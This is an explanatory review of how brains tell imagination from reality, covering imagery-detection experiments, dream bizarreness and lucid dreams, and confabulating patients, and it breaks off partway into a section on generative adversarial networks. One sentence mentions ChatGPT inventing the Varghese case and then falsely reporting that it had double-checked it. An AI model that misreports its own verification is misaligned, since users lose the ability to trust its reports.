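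A little evidence comes from healthy people who are prone to hallucinations. In a 2016 study described in Scientific American, healthy people listened for sentences hidden in noise while silently saying the same words to themselves. Those more prone to hallucinations reported hearing a voice more often, whether or not there was one. Garrison and Moseley's memory tasks had found no clear weakness in such people, so the problem may show up in judgments about the present and not in later memory. Lars Muckli, a neuroscientist at the University of Glasgow, proposes testing whether people with visual hallucinations mistake imagery for reality at different levels of imagery than other people do. Patients with Parkinson's disease would be one group to study, since around 40% of them have such hallucinations.

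### Confidence doesn't reveal the mistake

Someone who knows that imagining a striped grating makes them see one could allow for this by reporting less confidence than usual when they answer "yes, there was a grating". Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, tested this in two online experiments with 102 and 111 people. Participants looked for a grating while imagining the same grating, one at right angles to it, or nothing, and rated their confidence after every answer.

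Imagining the same grating lowered the criterion for answering "yes" from 0.22 to 0.01 in the first experiment and from 0.35 to 0.23 in the second. It had no clear effect on d'. This matches the worked example, where imagery adds as much to the signal on blank trials as on trials with a pattern.

In the first experiment, people's confidence in their "yes" answers did not reliably change when they had been imagining the grating. In the second, they were slightly more confident. The researchers also estimated how strong the signal had to be before people felt confident, and these cut-offs moved with the criterion for answering "yes". If participants had fully understood the effect of their imagery, the cut-offs would have stayed where they were. The estimates were precise enough to make full insight unlikely, but they don't rule out a little insight.

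Yet many participants knew about the effect in general, which apparently did little to help them notice it on individual trials. At the end of the second experiment, they rated how imagining the same grating had affected their answers, on a scale where 0 meant much less likely to say "yes", 50 meant no effect and 100 meant much more likely. The average rating was 68. But people who believed in a larger effect didn't reliably show a larger one (a correlation of 0.12), and their general beliefs had no clear relation to their confidence on individual trials.

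Ranjan and Odegaard's participants had the same trouble with imagined words. The threshold model provides a simple explanation for the results with gratings. If confidence depends on how far the combined signal exceeds the threshold, imagery that produces a false "yes" will also make the person more confident in that answer.

### Vividness or a dedicated signal

Stephen Fleming and Hakwan Lau both think that a higher-level process in the brain monitors activity in sensory areas, but they disagree about what it monitors, as *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty* (2025) explains. In Fleming's theory, the process assesses how strong a sensory representation is, and perhaps how reliable. Lau's theory adds a separate estimate of whether the representation came from the outside world or from the brain itself, similar to what the discriminator does in a generative adversarial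 network.

If an imagined grating and a real one produce equally strong brain activity, a person can't tell them apart by strength alone. They might be able to if the brain also has a dedicated signal for whether the grating was imagined or seen.

The grating experiments fit Fleming's theory well, and the review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) concludes that signal strength appears to be the dominant cue. But the experiments don't rule out Lau's theory, because a separate estimate of the source could also rest mostly on strength when a task offers few other clues, and Dijkstra and Fleming allow that frontal areas may work out both strength and source from the mixed signal. *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025) describes the fusiform study's result as a signal that higher brain regions monitor, which is consistent with either theory.

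Recordings from single neurons also haven't settled whether the brain uses signal strength to tell imagining from seeing. Wadia and colleagues trained a decoder, a program that reads brain activity, to tell whether a person was seeing or imagining an object. Fleming and Dijkstra, in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, note that it's unclear what the decoder used. If the neurons simply responded less during imagery, the decoder would have been using that difference in strength.

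The most direct attempt so far to find a dedicated source signal is a conference poster, *How does your brain know what's real?* (Ekhlasi, Olsson and colleagues, 2026). The team, which includes Dijkstra, used two public sets of brain scans from people who saw and imagined objects to search for regions where activity differed between seeing and imagining regardless of the object. They found candidates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the dorsal parietal cortex and the left ventral occipital cortex. Activity in these regions might signal whether an object was seen or imagined, but it might instead signal vividness, since people usually see things more vividly than they imagine them. The team has not yet tested whether any of these regions tracks the source when vividness is the same.

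Fleming now gives other cues a larger role. In their 2026 paper, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea conclude that the brain can't recognise imagination just by the deliberate control that goes with it, because some images come to mind unbidden and people also exert control when they pay attention to something real. Sensory detail isn't enough either, since some imagined scenes contain a lot of it. They therefore argue for a flexible process that weighs several cues, which is closer to Johnson's account of memory than a single threshold is.

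### Strength and sense

The idea that people judge reality by vividness goes back at least to David Hume in 1739. *Imagery* argues that vividness can't be the only criterion, because people can vividly imagine impossible objects. The review uses "strength" for a mixture of vividness, plausibility, controllability and anything else that helps to tell images from reality, so it is almost true by definition that strength separates the two. Dijkstra and colleagues measured something much narrower, the amount of activity in a visual area.

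A check on that activity can go wrong whether the content is sensible or absurd. Something similar happens in at least one artificial system, Gemma-3-27B, which processes both images and text. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts such as "dog" into the model's internal activity. The model reported seeing the absent object in 0% of trials at a low strength and 51% at a higher one.

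People can use what they know to overrule the impression that something is real. Patients with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some of their sight, generally understand that what they see isn't there. Dijkstra similarly says that healthy people could imagine a pink elephant very vividly without believing it was real, because they know that pink elephants don't exist. That knowledge might lead them to reject the image after it crosses the threshold, or it might raise the threshold in advance. Dijkstra's group is running experiments on the influence of context.

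Of the three checks, the threshold model describes the origin check, which depends on the strength of a signal and not on whether its content makes sense. The experiments behind the model couldn't have detected a plausibility check, because stripes that tilt left are as plausible as stripes that tilt right.

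## Why dreams are taken for real while they last

Someone who dreams of a talking cat usually accepts it and sees the absurdity only after waking up. Horton (2017), in *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake*, describes reality monitoring as deficient in dreams because people accept their surroundings without question unless they realise they are dreaming.

A dreamer who meets a talking cat may not notice that talking cats are impossible, or may notice without concluding that the cat is imaginary. People also believe dreams that contain nothing odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) quotes Descartes, who was often convinced in his sleep that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was really in bed. Whether oddness could help people recognise their dreams depends partly on how odd dreams are.

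### Scoring a dream element by element

In *Bizarreness of Lucid and Non-lucid Dream*, Yu and Shen (2020) had judges divide each dream report into elements of 14 types, including persons, places, actions, objects and emotions, and then mark each element as ordinary or bizarre. An element counted as bizarre if it was vague, as when the dreamer couldn't say who somebody was, or incongruous, meaning out of place, distorted, exotic or impossible. Other researchers also count discontinuity, in which people, things or places suddenly appear, vanish or change.

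Here is an invented dream report from someone whose grandmother lives far from the sea: "I was in my grandmother's kitchen, with a harbour outside. My brother was cooking. Somebody was with him, I don't know who. The cat told me to hurry up, which annoyed me. Then my brother was gone and my old teacher was there instead."

| Element | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The dreamer | Self | Ordinary |
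| Kitchen | Place | Ordinary |
| Harbour | Place | Incongruous (out of place) |
| Brother | Person | Ordinary |
| Cooking | Action | Ordinary |
| Somebody | Person | Vague |
| Cat | Animal | Ordinary |
| The cat's remark | Language | Incongruous (impossible) |
| Annoyance | Emotion | Ordinary |
| Teacher | Person | Discontinuous |

Four of the ten elements are bizarre, so the dream has a bizarreness density of 0.40. Real dreams usually score much lower.

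The scoring involves some judgment. For example, someone else might treat the cat and its remark as a single impossible animal. Yu and Shen's two judges independently gave the same bizarreness score to 92% of the elements in the final count, which excludes 110 elements on which they never agreed. Counting those as disagreements lowers the figure to about 87%, which is still high.

### Dreams compared with daydreams

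Domhoff (2007) warns that researchers should judge the oddness of dreams against relaxed waking thought, because such thought also jumps between topics and includes irrelevant memories. *Dreams and daydreams share unexpected patterns of bizarreness* (Petrova, 2026) describes such a comparison by Manuela Kirberg and Jennifer Windt of Monash University. Every day for several weeks, 21 people used a phone app to record one dream when they woke and one episode of mind wandering as soon as they noticed it. Judges then scored the 379 reports element by element.

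When Kirberg and Windt compared whole reports, dreams looked stranger than mind wandering. About half of the dream reports contained numerous bizarre elements, compared with a third of the mind wandering reports. But bizarre elements made up almost the same share of both, roughly 8% in dreams and 9% in mind wandering. Length may explain part of the discrepancy, because participants gave longer reports of their dreams. For example, a dream report with 50 elements, 8% of them bizarre, contains four bizarre elements, while a mind wandering report with 20 elements, 9% of them bizarre, contains about two.

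Dreams and mind wandering also differed in their kinds of oddness. Incongruity and vagueness were widespread in dreams. Only dreams contained characters who combined two people, or things that gradually turned into something else, such as a train that became a car. Discontinuity, where one thing replaced another, was twice as common in mind wandering as in dreams.

A sample of 21 people is small, and an older comparison had a different result. *Dreaming as mind wandering* (Fox, Nijeboer and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of 12 people in which bizarre elements were about twice as common in dreams as in waking fantasies. The figures also depend heavily on the method. The ordinary dreams in Yu and Shen's study had an average density of 20%, more than double Kirberg and Windt's figure. Yu and Shen's participants recalled a recent dream instead of recording one that morning, so they may have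 remembered a particularly strange one.

*Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams* (Elce, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, seems at first to contradict Kirberg and Windt. It analysed 3,366 reports from 207 adults, about half of them dreams and half waking experiences. Three language models rated each report's bizarreness on a nine-point scale, and the researchers took the median. Dreams scored 2.85 points higher than waking reports, a very large difference (Cohen's d = 1.88).

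But these ratings were for whole reports, and Kirberg and Windt also found dreams stranger by that measure. The waking reports also differed. Elce and colleagues texted participants once a day at unpredictable times and asked them to record what had just been going through their minds. Many participants must have been thinking about their work or their surroundings, so the study compares dreams with waking experience in general and doesn't show whether dreams are stranger than daydreams.

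### The prefrontal explanation

The standard explanation of why people don't question their dreams comes from the psychiatrist Allan Hobson, who held that changes in the brain during REM (rapid eye movement) sleep make thought illogical and take away self-reflection. He wrote that dreaming is itself a psychosis rather than a model of one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people report dreams after about 82% of awakenings from REM sleep and 43% of awakenings from other stages.

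In the 1990s, research groups led by Pierre Maquet and Allen Braun supported this account with brain scans that showed lower activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during REM sleep. On this view, a generator keeps producing scenes while the critic that would normally check them is inactive.

Fox and colleagues combined the results of six scanning studies that compared REM sleep with restful wakefulness. Activity during REM sleep was lower in seven clusters, most of them in the prefrontal cortex, and higher in areas involved in vision and memory. People often daydream while resting, so the comparison suggests that prefrontal activity is lower in REM sleep than in ordinary mind wandering.

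The details fit the standard explanation less well. Hobson and David Kahn attributed the loss of reality monitoring partly to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the frontal lobes. Fox and colleagues list no cluster with that label. The prefrontal clusters that were less active were in the rostrolateral and orbitofrontal cortex and the inferior frontal gyrus. The memory experiments that Simons and colleagues reviewed linked reality monitoring to the middle of the anterior prefrontal cortex, but the one midline prefrontal cluster in the REM results was more active than in waking rest. Six studies are too few to rule out a role for either region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in 2026, still describes the fall in dorsolateral activity as debated.

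The scans also did not directly measure what Hobson wanted to explain, because the researchers compared a stage of sleep with wakefulness rather than dreams that people questioned with dreams that they accepted. Fox and colleagues used REM sleep as a stand-in for dreaming, although evidence from brain damage shows that either can occur without the other.

Kirberg argues that bizarreness is normal whenever people's thoughts arise spontaneously with few constraints, whether they are asleep or awake, and is not a sign of faulty thinking. If her results with Windt are right, people also produce odd content when their minds wander, so REM sleep isn't necessary for it. Lower prefrontal activity could still explain why dreamers accept it.

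### Reflection inside dreams

The research that Horton reviews suggests that people reflect more in dreams than they would if the critic were inactive. People commented inwardly on events, reflected on themselves and found their intentions thwarted about as often in dreams as when awake. Dreams were more emotional and involved less choice, and how much people reflected on particular events also differed. Dream cognition researchers Tracey Kahan and Stephen LaBerge concluded that the differences may be a matter of degree, because they found every kind of thinking they looked for in both states.

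Elce and colleagues' results suggest that the difference in degree is large. On the same nine-point scale, their dream reports scored 1.77 points lower than waking reports for the narrator's thoughts and reasoning. This is compatible with Kahan and LaBerge's view, because a lower score doesn't mean that reasoning was absent.

Kahn and Hobson proposed reconciling the two sides by distinguishing thinking within a dream from thinking about the dream, a distinction Horton adopts. Someone who dreams of a burglar in the kitchen may sensibly decide to hide, keep quiet and look for a phone. This thinking within the dream resembles waking thought. The same person may never think about the dream itself and ask why the kitchen is on a ship, or whether there is a burglar at all. Horton also cites a study by Miloslava Kozmová and Richard Wolman, who found that people apply rational thought in bizarre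 dreams as well as ordinary ones.

This distinction narrows Hobson's explanation. The dreamer can still reason, but doesn't apply that reasoning to where the scene came from. So a high rate of reflection in dreams is weak evidence of reality monitoring, because a dreamer might reflect at length on whether to trust the burglar without ever considering whether the burglar is imaginary.

### What lucid dreams add

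In a lucid dream, the dreamer knows they are dreaming. Researchers have good evidence that this awareness occurs during sleep and isn't just a belief people form afterwards. Lucid dreamers can signal by moving their eyes in an agreed pattern, such as right-left-right-left, while instruments record their sleep. Some have answered sound cues from experimenters without waking up.

Comparing lucid dreams with ordinary ones is therefore better than comparing sleep with wakefulness, because the dreamer is asleep either way but is aware of dreaming only in lucid dreams. Yu and Shen cite an imaging study in which lucid dreaming went with more activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain. They also cite work by Elisa Filevich and colleagues, which found that lucid dreaming and monitoring one's own thoughts share some mechanisms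 in the frontopolar cortex. These findings support the prefrontal account better than the REM scans do. They don't establish that the extra activity causes the awareness, because lucid dreamers also do things that other dreamers don't, such as controlling the dream and remembering to signal.

Yu and Shen's results cast doubt on the popular idea that people become lucid when they notice something bizarre, at least as a general rule. They surveyed 326 Chinese students, 81% of whom had had at least one lucid dream. Sixty-seven of those who had lucid dreams relatively often then described their most recent lucid dream and their most recent ordinary one. The lucid dreams were less bizarre, with an average bizarreness density of 0.15 compared with 0.20 (p = 0.008). People who scored higher on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight in waking life also had less bizarre dreams.

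Yu and Shen suggest that better self-monitoring makes a dream less bizarre, and that bizarreness doesn't bring about lucidity. Their result could also arise if a single glaring oddity made someone lucid and the dreamer then steered the dream towards something more ordinary. The scores cover each dream as a whole, so they don't separate what came before the moment of realisation from what came after. Some participants had only a few lucid dreams a year, so they may have been describing a dream from months earlier. Still, ordinary dreams contained more oddities than lucid ones, and the people having them didn't realise they were dreaming, so oddness alone is clearly not enough to make someone lucid.

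People who are more aware in their dreams don't seem to have better reality monitoring when awake. In a memory test where healthy people had to ignore pictures familiar from earlier rounds, 18 people with high dream awareness had a more liberal criterion than 13 with low awareness, meaning they more readily accepted that a picture had already appeared in the current round. Sensitivity (d') didn't reliably differ between the groups, but a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected in groups this small. The test is only indirect evidence about dreams because it concerned when people had seen a picture, not whether they had imagined it.

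### Doubts about dream reports

Apart from eye signals and brain recordings, nearly everything researchers know about dreams comes from what people say after waking. Rosen (2013), in *What I make up when I wake up*, accepts that people have experiences during sleep but argues that their reports of them are often inaccurate. Memories of dreams fade quickly, and people tend to fill the gaps and make strange events more sensible.

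Rosen describes a person who, when woken from REM sleep, reported a dream of being chased without feeling any fear. In the morning, the same person described having been afraid. David Foulkes, who studied such changes, thought that people reason backwards from events to the feelings they must have had. Waking memories change in similar ways. When the psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked people to recall a story about ghosts, many left out most of the supernatural events, even though these were central to the plot.

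People may also rearrange a dream's events when they recall it. In another experiment, someone dripped water onto a sleeping man's back. He reported a dream in which he was singing in an opera when falling water struck the soprano, and he felt water on his back only after he ran over and bent down to her. Taken literally, his report means that water appeared in the dream before he felt it. Rosen suggests that he put the events in that order, or added some of them, after waking up.

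If people remove oddities as they remember a dream, the 8% figure is too low, and dreams may be odder than daydreams after all. Mind wandering reports are memories too, but they probably lose less because people record them while fully awake and within moments of the experience. Rosen's argument also weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute about reflection. A dreamer may have briefly wondered whether a scene was real and then forgotten doing so, or may have had no such thoughts and added them afterwards, as Foulkes's participant added the fear.

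There are reasons to trust at least some dream reports. Windt argues that they are good evidence when researchers wake people at chosen times and record their brain activity beforehand. People with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who lack the usual paralysis of REM sleep, often describe dreams that match the movements they were making. But these movements mostly confirm events in the dream, such as running or fighting, and don't show whether the sleeper doubted that an attacker was real.

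Some philosophers object instead that dreamers don't believe anything false. Ernest Sosa argues that dreamers only imagine they are awake, as a reader might imagine being a character in a novel. Jonathan Ichikawa adds that dream beliefs don't lead to action and that people drop them without revising them. But he also points out that a dreamer who mistakes such imaginings for beliefs is still deceived, though about their own state of mind. It makes little difference to reality monitoring which description is right, because in either case the dreamer fails to recognise that the scene comes from their own mind.

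### How people know that they are daydreaming

Someone on a bus who imagines phoning their landlord doesn't conclude that the call took place, even though nothing about it is implausible. If people recognised their imaginings only by noticing something implausible, ordinary daydreams would constantly fool them. Kirberg and Windt found that about 91% of the elements in mind wandering weren't bizarre.

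Comparing daydreams with dreams supports the same conclusion. If the two are about equally odd, oddness can't explain why people believe dreams but not daydreams. This comparison would be weaker support if dreams turned out to be odder, although an odder dream ought to be easier to recognise. The argument from plausible daydreams doesn't depend on how odd dreams are.

People often daydream without noticing that their attention has drifted, but that is different from believing what they are imagining. A passenger who imagines phoning their landlord may miss their stop without ever thinking that the landlord had answered. When researchers in Fox's group interrupted people at random moments, participants who had been mind wandering said they had been unaware of it 45% of the time. Kirberg and Windt's study could not capture such episodes, because its participants could report only the ones they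 noticed.

A more serious objection is that the call is implausible in context. The passenger can see the bus and feel the phone in their pocket, and neither fits with being in the middle of a conversation. Descartes proposed a similar test for dreams, saying he could be sure he was awake when he could connect his perceptions, without interruption, with the rest of his life. This test is broader than asking whether something could happen, and it requires a second source of information to compare the content with. A sleeping person has much less of that, because REM sleep blocks or weakens most signals from the senses.

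Dreams also resemble perception in ways unrelated to plausibility. In Elce and colleagues' study, dream reports scored 1.52 points higher than waking reports for visual experience and 1.58 points lower for how actively the narrator carried out the actions described. In Johnson's account of memory, both differences would make an event seem real, and the threshold model makes a similar prediction. Fox and colleagues report high activity during REM sleep in visual areas including the fusiform gyrus, where Dijkstra's group found the combined signal for imagery and perception. Perhaps dreams seem real because this signal is strong, even if the process that evaluates it works normally. This is a conjecture, because participants in the grating experiments were awake.

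Lucid dreams show that a strong signal isn't enough to make people take an experience for real. When lucid dreamers follow a moving object in a dream, their eyes move smoothly, as they do when people watch a real object. People's eyes don't move smoothly when they are awake and imagine one. In this respect, what lucid dreamers see is closer to perception than to ordinary imagery, yet they know they are dreaming. They must be using other evidence, or giving less weight to how real the scene looks.

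Thomas Hobbes objected to Descartes that someone might dream of applying the coherence test and passing it, which is a problem for any check made while asleep. ChatGPT's "double-checking" of the Varghese case had a similar weakness, because the same process produced both the invented case and the answer that reported the check.

After waking, people can usually compare a dream with their bedroom, their memories of the evening before and what other people tell them, but these checks sometimes fail. People with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, may believe for days or weeks that something they dreamt really happened, and some have acted on these beliefs with legal consequences.

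## What confabulating patients show about checking

People who are fully awake can also be certain of something false about where they are and what they should be doing. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who became a patient at the author's clinic after an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, burst near the front of her brain. She was convinced that she worked there and repeatedly walked out of therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. The sessions were good evidence that she was a patient, but they didn't change her mind.

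Her mistake doesn't fit any of the three checks well. She presumably had real memories of treating patients, so she wasn't mistaking something imagined for something that happened. Her belief that patients were waiting was also plausible for a psychiatrist in a hospital. It had been true for years, and she couldn't tell whether it still was.

Schnider calls this disorder behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. Patients have severe memory loss, are confused about the date and where they are, and act on false ideas that mostly come from real experiences, usually old habits.

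### A faulty answer and a failed check

According to the best-known general theory of confabulation, proposed in Hirstein's *Introduction* (2009), it results from two kinds of damage. The first is to a system that supplies knowledge, such as memory or vision. The second is to the processes, mostly in the frontal lobes, that normally check what that system delivers. In Anton's syndrome, for example, damage at the back of the brain makes people blind, and on Hirstein's theory further damage at the front stops them from realising it, so they insist that they can see.

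His main evidence for a separate second error is that many people make only the first. Patients with damage to the hippocampus but intact frontal lobes may remember very little, but they admit it and don't make things up. In this report's terms, their generator has lost its material but their critic still works.

According to Hirstein, a person confabulates if they confidently claim and believe something on poor grounds, and don't know the grounds are poor but should. The claim can still be true. Suppose a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia common in alcoholism, names the wrong day four times and then says "Tuesday" on a Tuesday. The last answer would pass a truth check, but the patient had no better grounds for it than for the other four.

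In *Brain Fiction*, a 2005 review of Hirstein's book of the same name, Levy objects that the theory has one stage too many. Many confabulations are so ordinary that they would convince anyone who didn't know the speaker had spent the past six months in hospital. Levy sees no reason to think that the process producing them is broken. Even wild stories might occur to healthy people all the time and be rejected before reaching awareness. If so, a failed check would be enough to explain confabulation.

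This objection is stronger against the claim that the story-making process is broken than against Hirstein's 2009 version, in which the first error is a loss of knowledge. A patient who tells an ordinary story about yesterday has still lost the memory of it.

Levy also suggests that some confabulators have neither error. After surgeons cut the connections between the two halves of a patient's brain, only the right half gets information about a key held out of sight in the left hand, but the left half does the talking. Asked what the object is, the patient may confidently answer "a pen". Levy thinks the patient could be explaining things normally, but without access to the facts. Hirstein would count the missing information as the first error, so their actual disagreement is about whether the check is damaged too. Hirstein suggests that cutting the connections between the two frontal lobes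 might have the same effect as damaging them. If Levy is right, a working check can still pass a false answer because it lacks the information needed to reject it.

Langdon (2009), in *Confabulation and delusion*, doubts that any single checking mechanism, broken or misdirected, could explain everything Hirstein calls confabulation. Hirstein may not need a single mechanism, because he suggests that people have several monitors, each responsible for some kinds of content. But that makes another of Levy's objections harder to answer. Some people who deny a serious disability are otherwise rational. Blindness affects almost everything a person does, so if only one monitor has failed, the others should still detect that something is wrong.

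### Schnider's picture test

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, introduced a test for the kind of error the psychiatrist made. People watch a long series of pictures and say "yes" whenever one repeats. In this first run they can rely on familiarity, because only pictures that have already appeared should seem familiar. Later they see the same pictures in a different order and must report only repetitions within the new run. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to sense whether they saw it in this run or only in the previous one.

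Healthy people find this task easy and make very few errors. With each new run, patients who confuse reality become more likely to report that pictures have already appeared in that run when they haven't, even if the runs are 30 to 60 minutes apart. Other patients with amnesia don't show this increase.

Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, summarise performance with a score for temporal context confusion (TCC):

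$$\text{TCC} = \frac{FP_2}{H_2} - \frac{FP_1}{H_1}$$

Here $H$ is the number of repetitions a person correctly reports in each run, out of 40, and $FP$ is the number of times they wrongly report one, out of 80. A hypothetical patient with 30 correct reports in each run, and 3 wrong reports in the first run and 18 in the second, would score 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In the group's earlier studies, healthy people and patients who didn't confabulate scored below 0.3, and patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation scored 0.3 or more.

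The score mixes sensitivity with bias. If the same patient could tell the runs apart as well as before but said "yes" more readily, 18 false positives would come with about 38 hits, and the score would still be 0.37. However, *An Electrophysiological Dissociation between Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering and Context Source Monitoring* (Bouzerda-Wahlen, Nahum and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients' difficulty is independent of their hit rate in later runs. A general readiness to say "yes" should have raised both hits and false positives.

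The test also tracks recovery. Patients who regained the ability to ignore the earlier run stopped confabulating and knew again where they were.

### A signal before recognition

Schnider attributes this ability to a "reality filter" in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes. When he compared the brain damage of 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, it overlapped most in the rear inner part of this region, called area 13. Healthy people who did a similar task in a scanner showed activity in the same area.

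Electrical recordings from the scalp suggest that the filter works fast. In healthy people, pictures produced a negative wave over the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after they appeared, except on their first appearance in the second run, which is where the patients make mistakes. Signs of learning and recognition came later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain decides whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is.

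This would explain why patients are so certain. If the filter fails, an old memory already counts as current by the time the person becomes aware of it, and they have no feeling of doubt to act on. But the recordings can't establish the order with certainty, because recognition might begin before scalp electrodes can detect it.

Schnider thinks the filter grew out of a much older ability called extinction, in which an animal learns that a signal no longer predicts a reward. In monkeys, area 13 contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The psychiatrist kept expecting her patients even though they never arrived. In an experiment, amnesic patients had to guess which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the right face as well as the others, but had more trouble switching when the target moved to the other face.

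Schnider also proposes that the filter labels thoughts as real or imagined when the brain stores them again, so that people know the next day whether they did something or only thought about it. Johnson's account includes no such labels. Schnider points out that confabulating patients may recall events they have only talked about as if they had lived through them. This fits his proposal, but Johnson's account also predicts this mistake if talking about an event produces a vivid image of it.

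### Errors in fairy tales

Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch attribute confabulation to a failure of strategic retrieval, the process by which people search for a memory and evaluate what they find. In their account, a question brings up the wrong memory, and the person then fails to notice that it is wrong. These two failures resemble Hirstein's two errors. Unlike Schnider's filter, which acts before the person knows a memory's content, the check they describe applies to that content after retrieval.

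Nahum and colleagues describe two studies. In 1997 Moscovitch and Melo gave patients cue words and asked for related personal experiences and historical events. Patients who confabulated supplied more false details about both. In 2006 Gilboa and colleagues had patients retell fairy tales and Bible stories, and those who confabulated again supplied more false details. These errors are difficult for Schnider's theory to explain, because a patient who puts the wrong animal in Little Red Riding Hood isn't confusing a past habit with a present duty.

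But some patients with extreme reality confusion make no such errors about general knowledge, so a poor check on content can't fully explain cases like the psychiatrist's. The content check and reality filtering also produce different signals in recordings from healthy people. When these people recognised that a picture only resembled one they had seen, the signal came at 200 to 300 milliseconds, as it does in reality filtering, but with the opposite polarity. The check on content may therefore sometimes happen earlier than the word "strategic" suggests.

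*Spontaneous confabulation, temporal context confusion and reality monitoring* (Turner, Cipolotti and Shallice, 2010) gives the best reason to think that reality monitoring fails as well. Turner and colleagues tested three confabulating patients with the same kind of aneurysm as the psychiatrist. They replicated the result of Schnider's picture test, but a different test of memory for time didn't show old memories intruding into the present. Unlike patients with similar aneurysms who didn't confabulate, the three patients also tended to mistake imagined events for real ones. According to the magazine Discover, they said they had heard many words they had only imagined.

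Confusing the past with the present can't produce that mistake, so Turner and colleagues argue for a broader failure of source monitoring. But Schnider's group cites an earlier study by Johnson, O'Connor and Cantor, in which a confabulating patient did no worse on source memory tasks than patients who didn't confabulate. Turner and colleagues tested three confabulating patients and the earlier study tested one, so both results could be right about the people tested.

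### Two kinds of checking in one experiment

Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues compared reality filtering with one form of source monitoring in a single task. Fifteen healthy adults first learned 156 drawings, each on a background of coloured circles or coloured squares. They then did two runs of the picture test in each of three blocks, and judged whether they had already seen each drawing on the same background in the current run.

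In the second run, some drawings came back on the other background. People had to remember the background to reject these, which is source monitoring. They could reject a drawing on its first appearance in that run just by sensing that it belonged to the earlier run. They took longer over the changed backgrounds (1,213 milliseconds against 1,005) and were right slightly less often (82% against 86%), though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically reliable.

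First appearances again produced a distinct signal at 200 to 300 milliseconds, which the researchers traced to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex. Changed backgrounds produced no distinct signal at that stage. From 400 milliseconds, responses throughout the second run differed from those in the first. The researchers interpret this difference as source monitoring because it hadn't appeared in tasks that required only reality filtering.

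The early result is more convincing than the later one. The late signal followed every kind of picture in the second run, so it might reflect another difference between the runs, such as the extra effort. The experiment also tested memory for backgrounds, which participants saw rather than imagined, so it doesn't separate Schnider's filter from the ability to tell imagined events from perceived ones, which Turner's patients seemed to lack.

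### Four kinds of confabulation

Nahum and colleagues asked whether confabulation is one disorder. They tested 29 patients with severe amnesia for four kinds of it.

| Kind | What the patient does | What went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Adds false words when recalling a list | None of the abilities tested |
| Momentary | Gives false answers to questions | Slow switching between tasks, filling gaps, a high TCC score |
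| Behaviourally spontaneous | Acts on false beliefs and is disoriented | Failure on both tests of reality filtering |
| Fantastic | Tells impossible or absurd stories | Severe, widespread impairment (one patient) |

Ten patients acted on their false beliefs. One thought he had to arrange a funeral for his wife and daughter, who regularly visited him in hospital. These ten had an average TCC score of 0.52, compared with 0.18 for the others. In the test with faces, they kept choosing the old face after 74% of the trials in which the target was missing, compared with 24% for the others. A rule based on those errors and a measure of delayed recall classified 93% of the patients correctly, although the researchers tested it on the same patients they had used to find it.

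Intrusions and acting on false beliefs each occurred without the other. One patient added 20 false words in the list test but never acted on a false belief, while another added none but did act on one. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation. It is better evidence for separate causes than a weak correlation, because if one failing check caused both problems and varied only in severity, every patient with the more serious problem should also have the milder one.

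The findings on momentary confabulation are less secure. Slow task switching accounted for 70% of the variation in false answers, but only 19 patients answered that questionnaire. They included the one fantastic confabulator, a man who said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter because he was a spy. He gave the most false answers and was extremely slow at switching, so his scores may have strengthened the result considerably.

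Nahum and colleagues also asked patients who "Princess Lolita" was. She doesn't exist, so anyone who describes her is filling a gap, much as a language model does when it gives an arbitrary wrong answer. Patients who invented more of these descriptions also gave more false answers about their own lives. But only 5 of the 25 patients invented any, and *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites several studies in which confabulating patients didn't fill gaps like this. Gap-filling may explain some momentary confabulation, but it is a poor explanation for the psychiatrist's behavior, because she wasn't answering a question when she left her therapy sessions.

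### More than one critic

Given these results, "the critic" is a simplification, because people seem to have at least two checks, one on whether a memory applies now and one on whether its content is right, and either can fail while the other works. Results from Turner's patients suggest that the check on whether something was imagined can also fail, but none of these studies has shown that it fails separately from the others.

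Separate symptoms don't always mean separate checks, though. The man with the spy story failed both tests of reality filtering, but he was apathetic and spent most of his time in his room. With more energy, he might have acted on his beliefs. Hirstein also mentions that the same checking processes may run on every thought but succeed with only some. The double dissociations are evidence against a single check that weakens uniformly, but they don't rule out a general check that lacks the information it needs in particular cases.

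A check can also reveal evidence against a belief without changing the belief. One patient in Bern, convinced that he was in Bordeaux, agreed that the view from his window didn't look like Bordeaux but still insisted that he knew where he was.

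## Whether training gives a generative model a critic

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a kind of generative model that learns by competing with a critic. The method trains two neural networks together. The generator turns random numbers into, say, images of faces. The discriminator, which acts as the critic, receives a mixture of real and generated images and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make its estimates more accurate, and the generator to make images that the discriminator rates as real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two networks to police and counterfeiters, who force each other to improve.

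### The best possible discriminator

Let $D(x)$ be the discriminator's estimate for image $x$, between 0 and 1. Its training objective rewards high estimates for real images and low ones for generated images:

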